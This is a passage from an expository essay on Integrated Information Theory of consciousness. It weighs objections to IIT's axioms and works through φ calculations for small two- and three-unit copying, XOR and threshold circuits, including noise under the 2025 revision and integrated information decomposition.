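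Cerullo's rival theory is less independent of IIT than it looks, because it borrows IIT's test of irreducibility. It subtracts what remains in a minimal partition, and this makes the chip's parts or the two hemispheres count separately. Both theories hold that a conscious system must be more than its parts, but they disagree about which quantity the whole must have more of. IIT 3.0 had also made feedback a requirement a year earlier, which brings the two closer. The objection still succeeds against the thought experiments, because circulation needs only two-way dependence and nothing in the photodiode, the camera or the divided brain shows that consciousness needs anything else. Tononi would have to explain why integrated information, rather than circulation, is the right quantity.

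### From axioms to postulates

According to IIT, the quantity follows from the nature of experience. The theory starts from *axioms*, properties taken to be true of every conceivable experience. It then restates each axiom as a *postulate*, a requirement on the substrate (the physical units that support the experience). The table gives the five pairs as Tononi and Boly state them. A preliminary axiom is that experience exists, and its physical counterpart is cause–effect power, the ability to "take and make a difference".

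| Axiom | Every experience… | Its substrate must have cause–effect power… |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsicality | exists for itself | within itself |
| Information | is this specific one | in its current state, over a specific cause and effect state |
| Integration | is a whole, not several separate experiences | as a whole set of units, irreducible to separate subsets |
| Exclusion | contains all it contains, neither less nor more | as this set of units, neither less nor more |
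| Composition | has a structure of distinctions and relations | through subsets whose causes and effects can overlap |

The camera chip fails the integration postulate, which requires that cutting the system change the probabilities of its past or future states. This postulate is about causes, whereas the axiom of integration is about what a person experiences, for example that the left and right sides of a bedroom appear together. The step from the axiom to the postulate therefore needs justification.

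IIT's proponents have described the step from axioms to postulates in several ways. Bayne notes that Oizumi and colleagues speak of deriving the postulates but also call them assumptions. Albantakis and colleagues write of inferring the "necessary and sufficient" properties of the substrate. A strict deduction seems out of reach. Epiphenomenalists, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry points out, hold that conscious states exist without causing anything, so the existence of experience does not by itself imply causal power. The same entry reports that Tononi adopted a weaker reading in 2015, on which the postulates are the best explanation of the axioms. Bayne thinks this is far more plausible, but a best explanation has to be better than its competitors, and he finds none considered in the IIT literature. One competitor would be circulation, since loops between the two halves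 of a visual system might also explain why a person sees both halves of the visual field together.

An integration postulate could also require synergy, meaning that the whole has a content that neither part has alone, as with the two inputs to XOR. Oizumi and colleagues' example of integration would support this stricter postulate, since a reader who sees the word "SONO" in the middle of a blank page does not experience a separate "SO" and "NO". IIT's postulate requires only that a system be irreducible to separate parts, and two units that swap states meet that requirement without any joint content. IIT does have a place for joint contents, in the distinctions that several units specify together, but a system can count as a complex without them.

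### Whether the axioms are self-evident

Bayne's main objection is that an axiom must be both self-evident and substantive, and that none of the five is both. The axiom of information, for example, is self-evident if it means only that each experience is the particular way it is, but that is true of everything. If it means that an experience requires a wide range of possible experiences, it is substantive, but achromatopsia (the loss of colour vision) counts against it, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a photodiode could be conscious. The axiom of integration has a similar problem. A person can hear birdsong and feel a dull pain in the calves without the two forming a whole as the parts of a word do, and patients with associative agnosia see the parts of an object without combining them into one.

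The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch defends IIT's axioms in The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Bayne*. She takes "self-evident" to mean evident on introspection, which leaves room for philosophers who disagree for theoretical reasons. Experiments on people who can report their experience can support the postulates, and hence the axioms. The axioms in turn support extending the theory to patients, animals and machines whose experience nobody can check. Bayne replies that introspection may show what human experience is like, but he struggles to see how it could show what every possible experience, including an octopus's, must be like. Mørch grants that this is difficult, but suggests that any theory covering such cases will need some principle that observation cannot verify. That may be true, but it doesn't show that IIT's principle is the right one.

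In the same symposium, Colin Klein argues that the photodiode conflicts with IIT's axioms, because its supposed experience lacks the several aspects that composition requires and has no components to integrate. The second point is weaker, since something without parts is trivially irreducible and IIT's minimal photodiode has two units. Tononi and Boly now call the many tiny complexes outside the brain's main one "ontological dust", which would not be conscious "in any meaningful way". This wording is softer than the claim that a photodiode has exactly 1 bit of consciousness. It conflicts less with intuition but doesn't specify where meaningful consciousness begins.

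Tononi and his co-authors have claimed different degrees of certainty for IIT's axioms. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, left open whether the axioms were valid, complete and independent. Tononi and Boly call them irrefutable and defend each by asking the reader to conceive of an exception. They argue that someone who imagines a flash and a bang as independent parts of an experience ends up imagining a "flashbang", which is again a whole. They also argue that an experience whose left side belonged to one person and right side to another is inconceivable.

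This answers the birdsong example, since integration now requires only that the sound and the pain occur in one experience. The achromatopsia example also loses its force, because the information axiom now requires only that an experience be "this one", and the large repertoire follows from that axiom. But the toaster objection applies again, because a toaster that is no particular toaster is just as inconceivable as an experience that is no particular experience. As the axioms become safer, more of the theory's content has to come from the postulates, which the conceivability test does not cover.

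Signorelli, Cea and Prentner (2026), in *We need to explain subjective experience*, are sympathetic to starting from experience but doubt that IIT has a method for it. According to the IIT Wiki's page *axioms and postulates*, IIT's proponents found the axioms through introspection and reasoning. Signorelli and colleagues reply that philosophers have heavily criticized introspection, and that IIT's proponents overlook other methods developed in phenomenology, the systematic study of experience. They also take up Moon and Pae's argument that if experience can occur without cognition, being certain about one's experience requires self-knowledge in addition to the experience itself, and that IIT doesn't explain how a subject gets that knowledge.

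Bayne would drop IIT's axioms and treat consciousness as a natural kind, like hepatitis. Doctors first found that certain signs occurred together, then discovered the viruses responsible, and could then test for the viruses directly. IIT could continue as a hypothesis about the mechanism behind the signs of consciousness, and Bayne counts its natural explanation of the unity of consciousness in its favour. IIT and its competitors would then all have to fit the case of the camera.

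### Message and meaning

IIT has another explanation for why the camera's million bits do not count. In an example from Zaeemzadeh and Tononi, Alice sees her house on fire and texts Bob. The meaning is in Alice's experience and in the experience the text triggers in Bob, not in the text itself, and communication succeeds if the two experiences have similar cause–effect structures. Like the text, a photograph is a message that needs someone to read it.

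Shannon information differs from integrated information in two ways that matter for the chip. Neighbouring photodiodes under the same lamp carry Shannon information about each other because they share an input, even if neither affects the other, whereas integrated information depends on units affecting each other. Shannon information also adds up across separate channels, which is how the chip gets its million bits, but integrated information does not.

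The distinction helps answer an objection from the philosopher John Searle, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Searle argues that information, such as the information in a book, exists only relative to a conscious observer and so can't explain consciousness. That is plausible for messages, but whether one unit affects another doesn't depend on an observer. It is harder to show that such effects amount to meaning. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi write that "the feeling is the meaning", which already assumes that a cause–effect structure is an experience. Two units that copy each other also have a cause–effect structure, so by their definition the pair has a little meaning for itself, even though each unit only takes on the other's state for one step.

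Critics have also accused IIT of confusing consciousness with passing on information. Merker, Williford and Rudrauf, whose abstract Bownds (2021) reproduces in *for consciousness theory mavens*, argue that Φ measures how effectively a differentiated network achieves "global information transfer". IIT would then imply that power grids and gene-regulation networks are conscious. Tononi, Boly and colleagues (2022), in *IIT, half masked and half disfigured*, answer that the theory's account of experience has "nothing to do with" information transfer.

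Both sides overstate their case. Integrated information requires some passing on of states between units, because if no unit's state affected another unit's later state, cutting the system would change nothing and Φ would be zero. In a pair of units that only copy each other's states, this passing on is also sufficient. But Φ does not simply measure transfer, since a one-way cable scores zero under the later versions.

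## Two-unit circuits that relay the same two bits

Comparing a copying pair with a one-way cable can't show what integrated information depends on, because the two also differ in how much information they transmit. A fairer test holds that amount fixed. Two binary units can transmit at most 2 bits from one moment to the next, and they reach this limit when each of their four joint states leads to a different next state. Four of the deterministic two-unit circuits in Griffith's comparison do this.

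In the self-keeping pair, units A and B each keep their own state. In the copying pair, each unit copies the other's state. In the XOR-and-keep circuit, A takes the XOR of both units while B keeps its own state. In the XOR-and-copy circuit, A takes the XOR while B copies A. The table shows the next state of A and B, in that order.

| Present state | Self-keeping pair | Copying pair | XOR-and-keep | XOR-and-copy |
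|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 01 | 01 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
| 11 | 11 | 11 | 01 | 01 |

No other kind of deterministic two-unit circuit carries 2 bits. Each of the 24 one-to-one mappings from four states to four next states is one of these circuits, possibly with A and B exchanged or with an output inverted. None of them can include an AND gate, because an AND gate is off three quarters of the time and so carries less than one bit.

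The four circuits differ in whether a unit combines inputs and whether each unit affects the other. The next table lists these two features and the circuits' scores, which are averaged over states.

| Circuit | Does a unit combine inputs? | Dependence between the units | 2008 measure (bits) | IIT 4.0 φs (ibits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-keeping pair | no | none | 0 | 0 |
| Copying pair | no | both ways | 2 | 2 |
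| XOR-and-keep | yes | one way | 1 | 0 |
| XOR-and-copy | yes | both ways | 2 | 2 |

In IIT 4.0, the score depends on how the units affect each other, not on whether a unit combines its inputs. Replacing one unit with an XOR leaves the score at 2 in the pair whose units copy each other, and at 0 in the pair whose units each keep their own state.

The four circuits don't include one with one-way dependence and no combining, because such a circuit cannot carry 2 bits. If B keeps its state and A copies B, both units end up in the same state and the pair carries only 1 bit. This 1-bit circuit scores 0 on both measures. For the pair to carry 2 bits, A's next state would also have to preserve A's previous state, which A can do only by combining it with B's.

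The 2008 measure is slightly different. For two units, its average equals the mutual information of the whole circuit minus the information each unit's present state carries about its own past. That information is 1 bit for a unit that keeps its state and zero for a unit that copies its partner. It is also zero for an XOR unit, because the partner's unknown state masks the unit's own past. The average therefore rises by 1 bit for each unit that copies or computes XOR, which gives 0, 2, 1 and 2 bits. Under this measure, XOR raises the average even when dependence runs only one way, but never by more than copying does.

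The table omits IIT 3.0 because Griffith's figures for it conflict. Griffith gives the copying pair a value of 2 on the cause side but 0 for cause and effect together. The two sides should match, because the pair swaps states and a swap is its own reverse. Griffith also gives a value of 0.5 for cause and effect together to the circuit in which A takes the XOR and B is always off. Nothing in that circuit affects B, so IIT 3.0's one-way cuts should reduce its score to 0.

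### Where the copying pair's score comes from

When both units of the copying pair are off, the next state is certain to be 00, whereas the probability of 00 averaged over all present states is 1/4. The pair therefore specifies its effect with 1 × log₂ (1 ÷ ¼) = 2 ibits of intrinsic information. It also specifies its cause with 2 ibits, because only 00 leads to 00.

A cut puts noise in place of the link from A to B, the link from B to A, or both. Each unit that loses its input is off with probability 1/2, and the loss is the logarithm of the ratio of the intact probability to the cut probability. The minimum partition is the cut with the smallest loss after each loss is divided by the number of connections that the cut could have severed.

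| Link cut | Probability of 00 after the cut | Loss (ibits) | Possible connections cut | Loss per connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B to A | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1/4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

All three cuts have the same corrected loss. Albantakis and colleagues break such ties by choosing the cut with the largest uncorrected loss, which makes the copying pair's score 2. They justify this rule with their "principle of maximal existence", which holds that what exists is what exists the most. Choosing the smallest uncorrected loss would have given 1, so half of the score depends on a convention for breaking ties.

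The convention doesn't affect the comparison with XOR. In the XOR-and-copy circuit, noise on either link also turns the receiving unit into a fair coin toss, so the three cuts have the same losses and tie in the same way. The two circuits would therefore have equal scores whichever rule the analyst used. In the XOR-and-keep circuit, B never responds to A, so cutting the link from A to B changes no probability, and the score is 0 without any tie.

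Albantakis and colleagues note that the loss across a cut can never exceed the number of connections that the cut could sever. For two units that number is at most 2, so the copying pair already has the highest possible score, and an XOR could not have improved on it. Copying in both directions is therefore enough to reach the maximum, but this test cannot show whether joint computation can raise a score that is below the maximum. Testing that requires circuits with more units.

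### Why circuits that combine more often score less

Several two-unit circuits that carry less than 2 bits score below the copying pair, even though both of their units combine inputs. One has an AND unit and an XOR unit, each with inputs from both units. Together they add their two previous states as binary digits, with the AND unit holding the carry and the XOR unit holding the last digit. The circuit carries 1.5 bits, and its average φs is 0.5.

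Only one state contributes to that average. When the AND unit is on and the XOR unit is off, which happens a quarter of the time, the circuit scores 2, the same as the copying pair. In the other states that the circuit can reach, the AND unit is off, and since its own state is one of its inputs, it will stay off whatever its partner does. Cutting the link from the partner then changes nothing, so the score is 0.

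An AND unit paired with an OR unit scores 0 in every state for a similar reason. When the AND unit is off, the OR unit has no effect on it. The AND unit is on only when both units are on, and then it has no effect on the OR unit. Two XOR units always respond to both inputs, but their circuit averages only 1 ibit. Both units compute the same thing, so each present state has two possible previous states, each with a probability of one half. This halves the score on the cause side.

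A copying unit responds to its partner in every state, and a copying pair never reaches the same state from two different earlier states. With AND and OR, changing one input sometimes has no effect on the output, and different earlier states can lead to the same present state. Their low scores reflect these two properties and don't show that IIT 4.0 penalizes joint computation as such.

Griffith's three-unit circuits show the same pattern. In a copying ring, each unit copies its neighbour. In the other circuits, each unit receives input from all three units, including itself, and turns on if the number of active inputs reaches a threshold of 1 (OR), 2 (majority) or 3 (AND). The values are averages over states, with φs in ibits and the other two quantities in bits.

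| Three-unit circuit | Mutual information between past and present | IIT 4.0 φs | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying ring | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Thresholds 1, 1, 1 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Thresholds 1, 2, 1 | 1.41 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Thresholds 1, 2, 3 | 1.81 | 0 | 1 |

The circuit with thresholds 1, 2 and 3 counts how many units were on, because the same number turn on at the next step. It has the most varied units and the most synergy of the circuits in the table, yet its φs is 0. Griffith describes complexity as a combination of interdependence and diversity, and argues that a measure of irreducibility should at least be related to complexity. IIT 4.0 instead ranks these circuits in the opposite order to their complexity.

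The ring scores 2 ibits because of the correction for size, which divides the loss from each partition by the number of connections the partition could sever. Cutting all the inputs to one unit severs one link out of two possible connections, a loss of 0.5 per possible connection. Isolating all three units severs three links out of six, which is also 0.5. The minimum partition keeps one link of the ring and cuts every other connection between units. It severs two links out of five possible connections, a loss of 0.4 per possible connection and 2 ibits in total. In *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy*, Tanabe (2026) proves that the minimum partition of a copying ring with three or more units always severs exactly two links. Without noise, such a ring therefore scores 2 ibits regardless of its size.

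Joint computation can still score higher, as a different three-unit circuit shows. In this circuit, A takes the XOR of B and C, B takes the XOR of A and C, and C turns on if an odd number of the three units were on. Like the ring, the circuit sends each of its eight states to a different next state, so it carries 3 bits. Noise on any link randomizes the unit that receives it, and every cut loses at least half an ibit per possible connection. Several cuts tie at one half. The tie-breaking rule selects the one that isolates all three units, which gives a score of 3 ibits, compared with 2 for the ring.

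The XOR circuit scores higher because each unit depends on both of the others, so any cut changes the circuit substantially. A copying unit can depend on only one other unit. Joint computation can therefore raise φs in a circuit of three or more units by letting each unit depend on more of the others, though a loop can have a positive score without it.

The 2008 measure also gives copying a higher value than more varied rules. *A Principled Infotheoretic ϕ-like Measure* (Griffith, 2014) compares a copying ring of four units with circuits whose units each receive input from all four. The ring has 2 bits in every state. The most varied of the other circuits, with thresholds 4, 3, 2 and 1, averages 1.65 bits and never exceeds 1.68.

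Another comparison from 2014 shows that the 2008 measure depends heavily on where units get their inputs, even when the rule and the amount of information are fixed. The circuit has three AND units with two inputs each and carries 2 bits. If each unit takes its inputs from the other two, the measure averages 2 bits. If each takes them from itself and one other unit, it averages only 1.07. Each unit still combines two inputs, but some of the information now stays within a unit, where a cut can't remove it.

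Duplicating a computation can lower the 2008 score for the same reason. The circuit's average score is 0.5 bits when A computes AND and B is always off, and it drops to 0.19 bits when B computes the same AND. B's state then gives no information about the whole circuit's past beyond what A's state gives, but it does give 0.31 bits about B's own past, which the measure subtracts.

### Does anything come together in a copying pair?

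Griffith objects to the copying pair's score more directly than the argument from complexity does. The pair has no place where the information "comes together", because each unit has one incoming wire and never has access to both bits. Griffith asks whether a brain made of two identical hemispheres that simply copied their states back and forth would have a single experience, and answers that it would not.

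IIT 4.0 may well imply the same about that brain. If each neuron copies its counterpart in the other hemisphere, the brain consists of many copying pairs with no connections between them, so the φs of the whole brain is 0, like that of the camera chip. The example counts against the theory only if each hemisphere is a single unit with two states, and intuitions about brains are unreliable for something that simple.

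Griffith would require the bits to be combined and proposes four measures based on synergy. All four divide the system's past and future into parts but leave its present state whole. The measure closest to IIT 4.0 takes the smaller of two synergies, one among the past parts and one among the future parts. It was 0 for every circuit Griffith tried, so the main comparison uses only the past. A looser measure counts all the synergy among past and future parts taken together. A third measure joins each part's past to its own future before calculating synergy, so only synergy between different parts counts. The strictest counts only information about the present that cannot be reduced to any subset of the past and future parts, which makes it 0 for every deterministic circuit.

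On the cause side, the circuit of an AND and an XOR unit has 1 bit of synergy and the copying pair has none, as Griffith intended. But the XOR-and-copy and XOR-and-keep circuits also have no synergy, even though each contains a unit whose next state depends on two inputs. This is because they are reversible. In all four 2-bit circuits, the present state determines both units' previous states exactly, so each previous state alone provides a full bit about the present. These two bits don't overlap and add up to the total of 2, so no information is available only from the two inputs together.

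The same calculation gives 0 for any reversible deterministic circuit, regardless of its size or how many XOR units it contains. For example, it gives 0 for the three-unit circuit that scored 3 ibits, although every unit in that circuit combines at least two inputs.

This is a serious problem, because the XOR-and-copy circuit meets the condition in Griffith's own argument. Two bits come together in its XOR unit, yet Griffith's measure gives it 0, the same as the copying pair. An observer who sees both units can recover the two inputs by reading A's earlier state from B, then using it with A's present state to work out B's earlier state. But no unit in the circuit does this decoding. Because the measure treats the present state as a whole, it misses a combination that physically took place but that an observer could undo.

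One remedy would be to calculate synergy separately for each unit and add the results. The four circuits would then score 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the measure would match joint computation exactly. Griffith considers dividing the present state this way but rejects the idea, partly because the measure would no longer treat the system as a whole and partly because it can count the same synergy twice. In the circuit of two XOR units, for example, each unit has 1 bit of synergy, which gives a sum of 2 bits, but the whole circuit carries only 1 bit because the units always agree.

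Leaving the present whole is also why synergy can't distinguish copying from keeping. Exchanging the two outputs turns a self-keeping pair into a copying pair, but synergy doesn't depend on which unit holds which bit. In 2014 Griffith proved that an earlier synergy-based measure must give the two pairs equal values. Griffith thought it would be sensible to count copying as "mildly integrative", but that cutting a system into parts means copying between them counts either fully or not at all. Griffith preferred not at all, mainly because copying rings would otherwise score higher than more varied circuits.

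### The case for counting mutual copying

The opposing argument starts from Albantakis and colleagues' requirement that a unit counts as part of a system only if it both affects the rest of the system and is affected by it. The copying pair meets this requirement as well as any pair could, since neither unit's next state can be predicted from that unit alone.

A defender of IIT can also say that exchanging the outputs is a real physical change. All four 2-bit circuits go from 00 to 00, so predicting the next state from 00 doesn't distinguish them. But if the wires between the units are cut, the self-keeping pair continues as before, while the copying pair loses both bits. Tanabe extends this point to noisy networks of any size in which each unit copies one unit and is copied by one unit. When all units are in the same state, every such wiring gives the same probabilities for the next state,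 but only wirings that form a single loop have a positive φs for the network as a whole. If unity depends on what holds a system together causally, the score should depend on such differences, which synergy misses.

The reply to the complexity argument is that φs was never meant to measure variety. In IIT 4.0, Φ is the quantity of consciousness, and a copying ring could have a high φs and a low Φ. This is a fair reply to the argument about how the three-unit circuits are ranked, but it doesn't answer the objection that the copying pair doesn't combine any information, because a positive φs makes the pair a candidate for having an experience.

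The copying pair's score also depends on the time step. After two steps, each unit has its own original state back, so over two steps the pair is identical to a self-keeping pair and scores 0 on the 2008 measure. The XOR-and-copy circuit still scores 2 over two steps and returns to its starting state only after three. Under IIT, the correct time step, like the correct set of units, is the one that gives the highest score, so the copying pair is scored over a single step. This rule settles the calculation, but it means the pair counts as unified because each unit passes its state to the other at one step and gets it back at the next.

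The case for mutual copying therefore succeeds in defending φs as a measure of two-way dependence, since it gives a clear reason not to count the copying pair as two separate units. It gives much less reason to think that this kind of dependence is enough for an experience, which is the claim Griffith objects to.

### The 2025 revision

The 2025 revision, *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, changes these scores drastically, but not because of this dispute. It adds the requirement that a system have alternatives open to it. For example, a single unit might always keep its state. An experimenter can set it to on or off and see that the two cases differ. But once the unit is on, it can only stay on, so according to the revision it makes no difference to itself.

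The revision measures the alternatives with *intrinsic differentiation*, −log₂ p(s′|s), where p(s′|s) is the probability of the specified effect state s′ given the present state s. Differentiation is 0 if that effect is certain and grows as it becomes less probable. The revision renames IIT 4.0's intrinsic information *intrinsic specification*. Both quantities have counterparts on the cause side, which use the probability of the specified cause given the present state. Intrinsic information now means the smallest of these four values. The new φs is the smallest of intrinsic information, the cause-side loss and the effect-side loss across the minimum partition.

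In a deterministic circuit, the next state is certain, so differentiation on the effect side is −log₂ 1 = 0. All four 2-bit circuits therefore score 0, as does every other deterministic circuit, whether it copies, computes XOR or does nothing. Griffith doesn't object to this in principle but sees no theoretical reason to exclude deterministic systems from consciousness. The revision excludes them because it uses a stricter definition of an alternative. In IIT 4.0, a system had alternatives if it would have behaved differently from another starting state. In the revision, more than one next state must be possible from the present one.

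Testing whether the revision favours copying or computing requires noise. Suppose each unit ends up in the wrong state 10% of the time, independently of the other, and both units are now off. In the copying pair, the most probable next state is 00, with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Differentiation is −log₂ 0.81 = 0.304 ibits. Specification is 0.81 × log₂ (0.81 ÷ 0.25) = 1.374 ibits, and the minimum partition, which cuts both links, loses the same amount. The cause side gives identical values. Differentiation is the smallest of these values, so φs is 0.304 ibits.

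For two XOR units with the same noise, the most probable next state is again 00, with the same probability (0.81) and differentiation (0.304). The other values change because two previous states now lead to 00. The probability of 00 averaged over all present states is 0.41, which lowers specification on the effect side to 0.796. On the cause side, the previous states 00 and 11 are equally likely at 0.494 each, differentiation is 1.018, and specification is 0.485. The loss across the minimum partition is 0.838. The smallest value is still 0.304, so the two XOR units score the same as the copying pair.

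We can learn little about copying and XOR from this agreement, because the value −log₂ 0.81 depends only on how noisy the units are. With little noise, differentiation is the smallest of the quantities and sets φs, so all circuits that pass the test of two-way dependence get the same value. More noise raises the differentiation, so the other quantities can determine φs. The table gives φs in ibits for state 00.

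| Circuit | No noise | 10% noise | 25% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-keeping pair | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| XOR-and-keep | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copying pair | 0 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| XOR-and-copy | 0 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Two XOR units | 0 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

At 25% noise, the copying pair scores well above the two XOR units, again because the XOR units merge different pasts. The XOR-and-copy circuit matches the copying pair at every noise level. The revision changed how the score responds to reliability, but among the 2-bit circuits the score still depends on whether each unit affects the other, not on whether a unit combines its inputs.

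Tanabe derives an exact formula for copying rings under the revision. If each of n units copies correctly with probability η, and all units are in the same state, φs is the smaller of 2ηⁿ log₂(2η) and −n log₂ η. The first term is the loss from cutting two links, and the second is the differentiation. For the copying pair, the formula agreed with PyPhi, the standard software for IIT calculations, at all 101 noise levels tested. The pair's φs peaks at 0.75 ibits, at about 23% noise. In larger rings, φs peaks at lower noise, and the peak approaches 1 ibit as n grows but never reaches it. Before the revision, a noise-free ring of any size had a φs of 2 ibits.

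Noise also changes the scores of the individual units in the self-keeping pair, though the pair as a whole still scores 0. The revision treats a single unit as irreducible by definition because it has no parts to separate, so all of its intrinsic information counts as integrated. A unit that keeps its own state with 10% noise has a φs of 0.15, and the maximum is 0.43, at about 26% noise. The self-keeping pair is therefore two complexes of one unit each. A positive score requires two-way dependence only in systems of at least two units, since a single unit can have a positive score by passing its state only to itself.

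## Three circuits with equal scores and different information flow

Copying and XOR often get the same score in the two-unit comparisons, and that score does not show what the circuits do with their information. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2025) show in *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* that information flows differently through three circuits with the same score.

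Each circuit has two binary units whose previous states are independent fair coin tosses. In the copy circuit, unit 2 copies the previous state of unit 1, and unit 1 takes a random new state. In the XOR circuit, unit 1 takes the XOR of both units' previous states, and unit 2 takes a random new state. In the parity circuit, the pair takes a random new state with the same parity as the old one, so 00 and 11 each lead to 00 or 11, and 01 and 10 each lead to 01 or 10.

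The score is the *whole-minus-sum* measure, a version of integrated information meant for recorded data. It starts with the mutual information between the pair's previous state (X₁, X₂) and its next state (Y₁, Y₂), and subtracts what each unit's previous state reveals about that unit's own next state:

whole-minus-sum = I(X₁,X₂; Y₁,Y₂) − I(X₁; Y₁) − I(X₂; Y₂)

In all three circuits the four possible next states are equally likely, so the next state has an entropy of 2 bits. Knowing the previous state removes 1 bit of this, so the first term is 1 bit in each circuit. The remaining bit comes from unit 1's coin toss in the copy circuit, unit 2's coin toss in the XOR circuit, and the choice between two states of the same parity in the parity circuit.

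The other two terms are zero in all three circuits. In the copy circuit, unit 1's next state is random, and unit 2 copies unit 1's previous state. In the XOR circuit, unit 1's previous state doesn't help predict its next state unless unit 2's previous state is also known. In the parity circuit, each unit is on half the time, whatever the previous state was. All three circuits therefore score 1 bit.

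### Sixteen types of information flow

The usual decomposition sorts the information that two sources give about a target into redundant, unique and synergistic parts. If the sources are two units and the target is their joint next state, this shows which units held the information before but not which hold it afterwards. Mediano and colleagues therefore apply the same categories to the next state too, in a method called *integrated information decomposition*. For example, information that only unit 1 held might end up only in unit 2, in each of the two units, or only in the two taken together. With four categories before (redundant, unique to unit 1, unique to unit 2, synergistic) and four after, there are 16 types of information, which add up to the mutual information between the previous and next states.

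Mediano and colleagues sort the types into six groups. Storage covers information that stays in its category, and transfer covers information that moves from one unit to the other. Duplication covers information that one unit held and both now hold, and erasure is the reverse. In "downward causation", synergy ends up as information in individual units, and "upward causation" is the reverse. All six groups describe statistical patterns, which need not reflect what causes what.

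Each of the three circuits contains a single type:

- **Copy circuit:** The whole bit is in the mutual information between unit 1's previous state and unit 2's next state. Unit 2's previous state and unit 1's next state carry nothing, so nothing is redundant. The bit was unique to unit 1 and is now unique to unit 2, which is pure transfer.
- **XOR circuit:** Neither previous state gives any information alone, so the bit starts as synergy. Only unit 1's next state carries it, so it ends as information unique to unit 1.
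- **Parity circuit:** No single unit carries any information, before or after. The bit is synergy at the start and synergy at the end.

These results hold for a broad range of redundancy measures. *Beyond integrated information* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2019), an early version of the work, proves them for any measure that meets a few conditions, including the condition that redundancy never exceeds the information either source gives alone.

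The copy circuit gets its score only because unit 1 does not keep its state. If unit 1 kept its state while unit 2 copied it, unit 1's current state would perfectly predict its next state, and the whole-minus-sum score would be 1 − 1 = 0. The same bit would still pass along the same wire between the units.

### Transfer entropy also counts synergy

The usual measure of information transfer is *transfer entropy*. The transfer entropy from unit 1 to unit 2 is I(X₁; Y₂ | X₂), the extra information that unit 1's previous state gives about unit 2's next state once unit 2's previous state is known. In the copy circuit it is 1 bit, as expected.

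Transfer entropy is also 1 bit in the XOR circuit, from unit 2 to unit 1. Unit 1's previous state alone leaves its next state completely uncertain, but the previous states of both units together determine it. Unit 1's next state alone doesn't reveal unit 2's previous state, however, so no information has been transferred in the ordinary sense. In the parity circuit, transfer entropy is zero in both directions, even though the pair's past constrains its future.

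According to the decomposition, transfer entropy from unit 1 to unit 2 is the sum of four types of information flow. Only one is pure transfer. Another is duplication, and the other two start as synergy, with one ending up in unit 2 alone and the other in both units. Synergy that ends up in both units counts towards transfer entropy in both directions, so adding the two directions counts it twice. In the pair of XOR units from the earlier comparison, transfer entropy is 1 bit each way, or 2 bits in total, but the circuit carries only 1 bit from past to future.

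The mixture also matters in real data. Mediano and colleagues analysed recordings of breathing and heartbeat from 40 healthy people watching the film *Fantasia*. Transfer entropy was higher from breath to heart than from heart to breath, as earlier studies had found. Most of it was synergy that ended up in the heartbeat, and pure transfer did not differ significantly between the directions. Duplication was higher from heart to breath.

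They also examined 1,053 sets of time series, including brain recordings, astronomical data and simulated oscillators. Variables that stored more information about their own future tended to have higher transfer entropy, with an average correlation of 0.17. Duplication counts as both storage and transfer entropy, because the information stays in one variable and also appears in another. After they controlled for duplication, the average correlation fell to −0.001.

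### Which measures respond to which types

*Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2021) describes how to build a circuit for each type of information flow, in order to compare measures of integration. The result of a coin toss is written into the previous state of two units in one of three ways: both units show it (redundant), one unit shows it while the other is random (unique), or the pair is random except that its parity matches the coin (synergistic). The same result is then written into the next state in any of these ways.

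They tested whole-minus-sum and three other measures: causal density (the average of the two transfer entropies), geometric integrated information (the distance to the nearest model in which each unit's next state depends only on its own past) and Griffith's 2014 synergy-based measure. The table shows whether each measure is positive, negative or zero when only one type is present.

| Before → after | Whole-minus-sum | Causal density | Geometric | Synergy-based |
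|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant → redundant | − | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Redundant → unique | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Redundant → synergistic | + | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unique → redundant | 0 | + | + | 0 |
| Unique → unique, same unit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unique → unique, other unit | + | + | + | 0 |
| Unique → synergistic | + | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Synergistic → redundant | + | + | + | + |
| Synergistic → unique | + | + | + | + |
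| Synergistic → synergistic | + | 0 | 0 | + |

Only the synergy-based measure is zero for pure transfer. The other three are positive for both the copy circuit and the XOR circuit, so a positive score on any of them can't show whether a system combines information or only passes it on. Causal density and geometric integrated information also don't detect information that ends up only in the pair as a whole, as in the parity circuit. Mediano and colleagues conclude that the measures capture different things and are not rival estimates of one quantity called integration.

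### Why the whole-minus-sum score can be negative

The score in the table is negative because the formula subtracts the same shared bit twice, once for each unit. Suppose the two units are always in the same state, and both flip at every step. The pair carries 1 bit from past to future, and each unit's current state perfectly predicts its next one. The score is therefore 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 bit.

The whole-minus-sum score can be negative only if the units' previous states are correlated. When the previous states of two units are independent fair coin flips, the score equals the 2008 measure averaged over states, which is never negative because it is an average of relative entropies. The problem therefore arises mainly in recorded data, where units are rarely independent.

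Mediano and colleagues correct the score by adding the shared information back once. The two units that flip together then score 0. In a simulation of whole-brain activity, the original score, averaged over pairs of regions, becomes sharply negative near the coupling strength that best matches data from awake people, but the corrected score peaks there.

The correction also removes an oddity in the earlier two-unit circuits, where the 2008 measure dropped from 0.5 to 0.19 bits when a second unit computed the same AND as the first. If we define the shared information as the smallest amount that any previous state gives about any next state, it is 0.31 bits here, and adding it back restores the score to 0.5 bits.

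### How far the result applies to IIT

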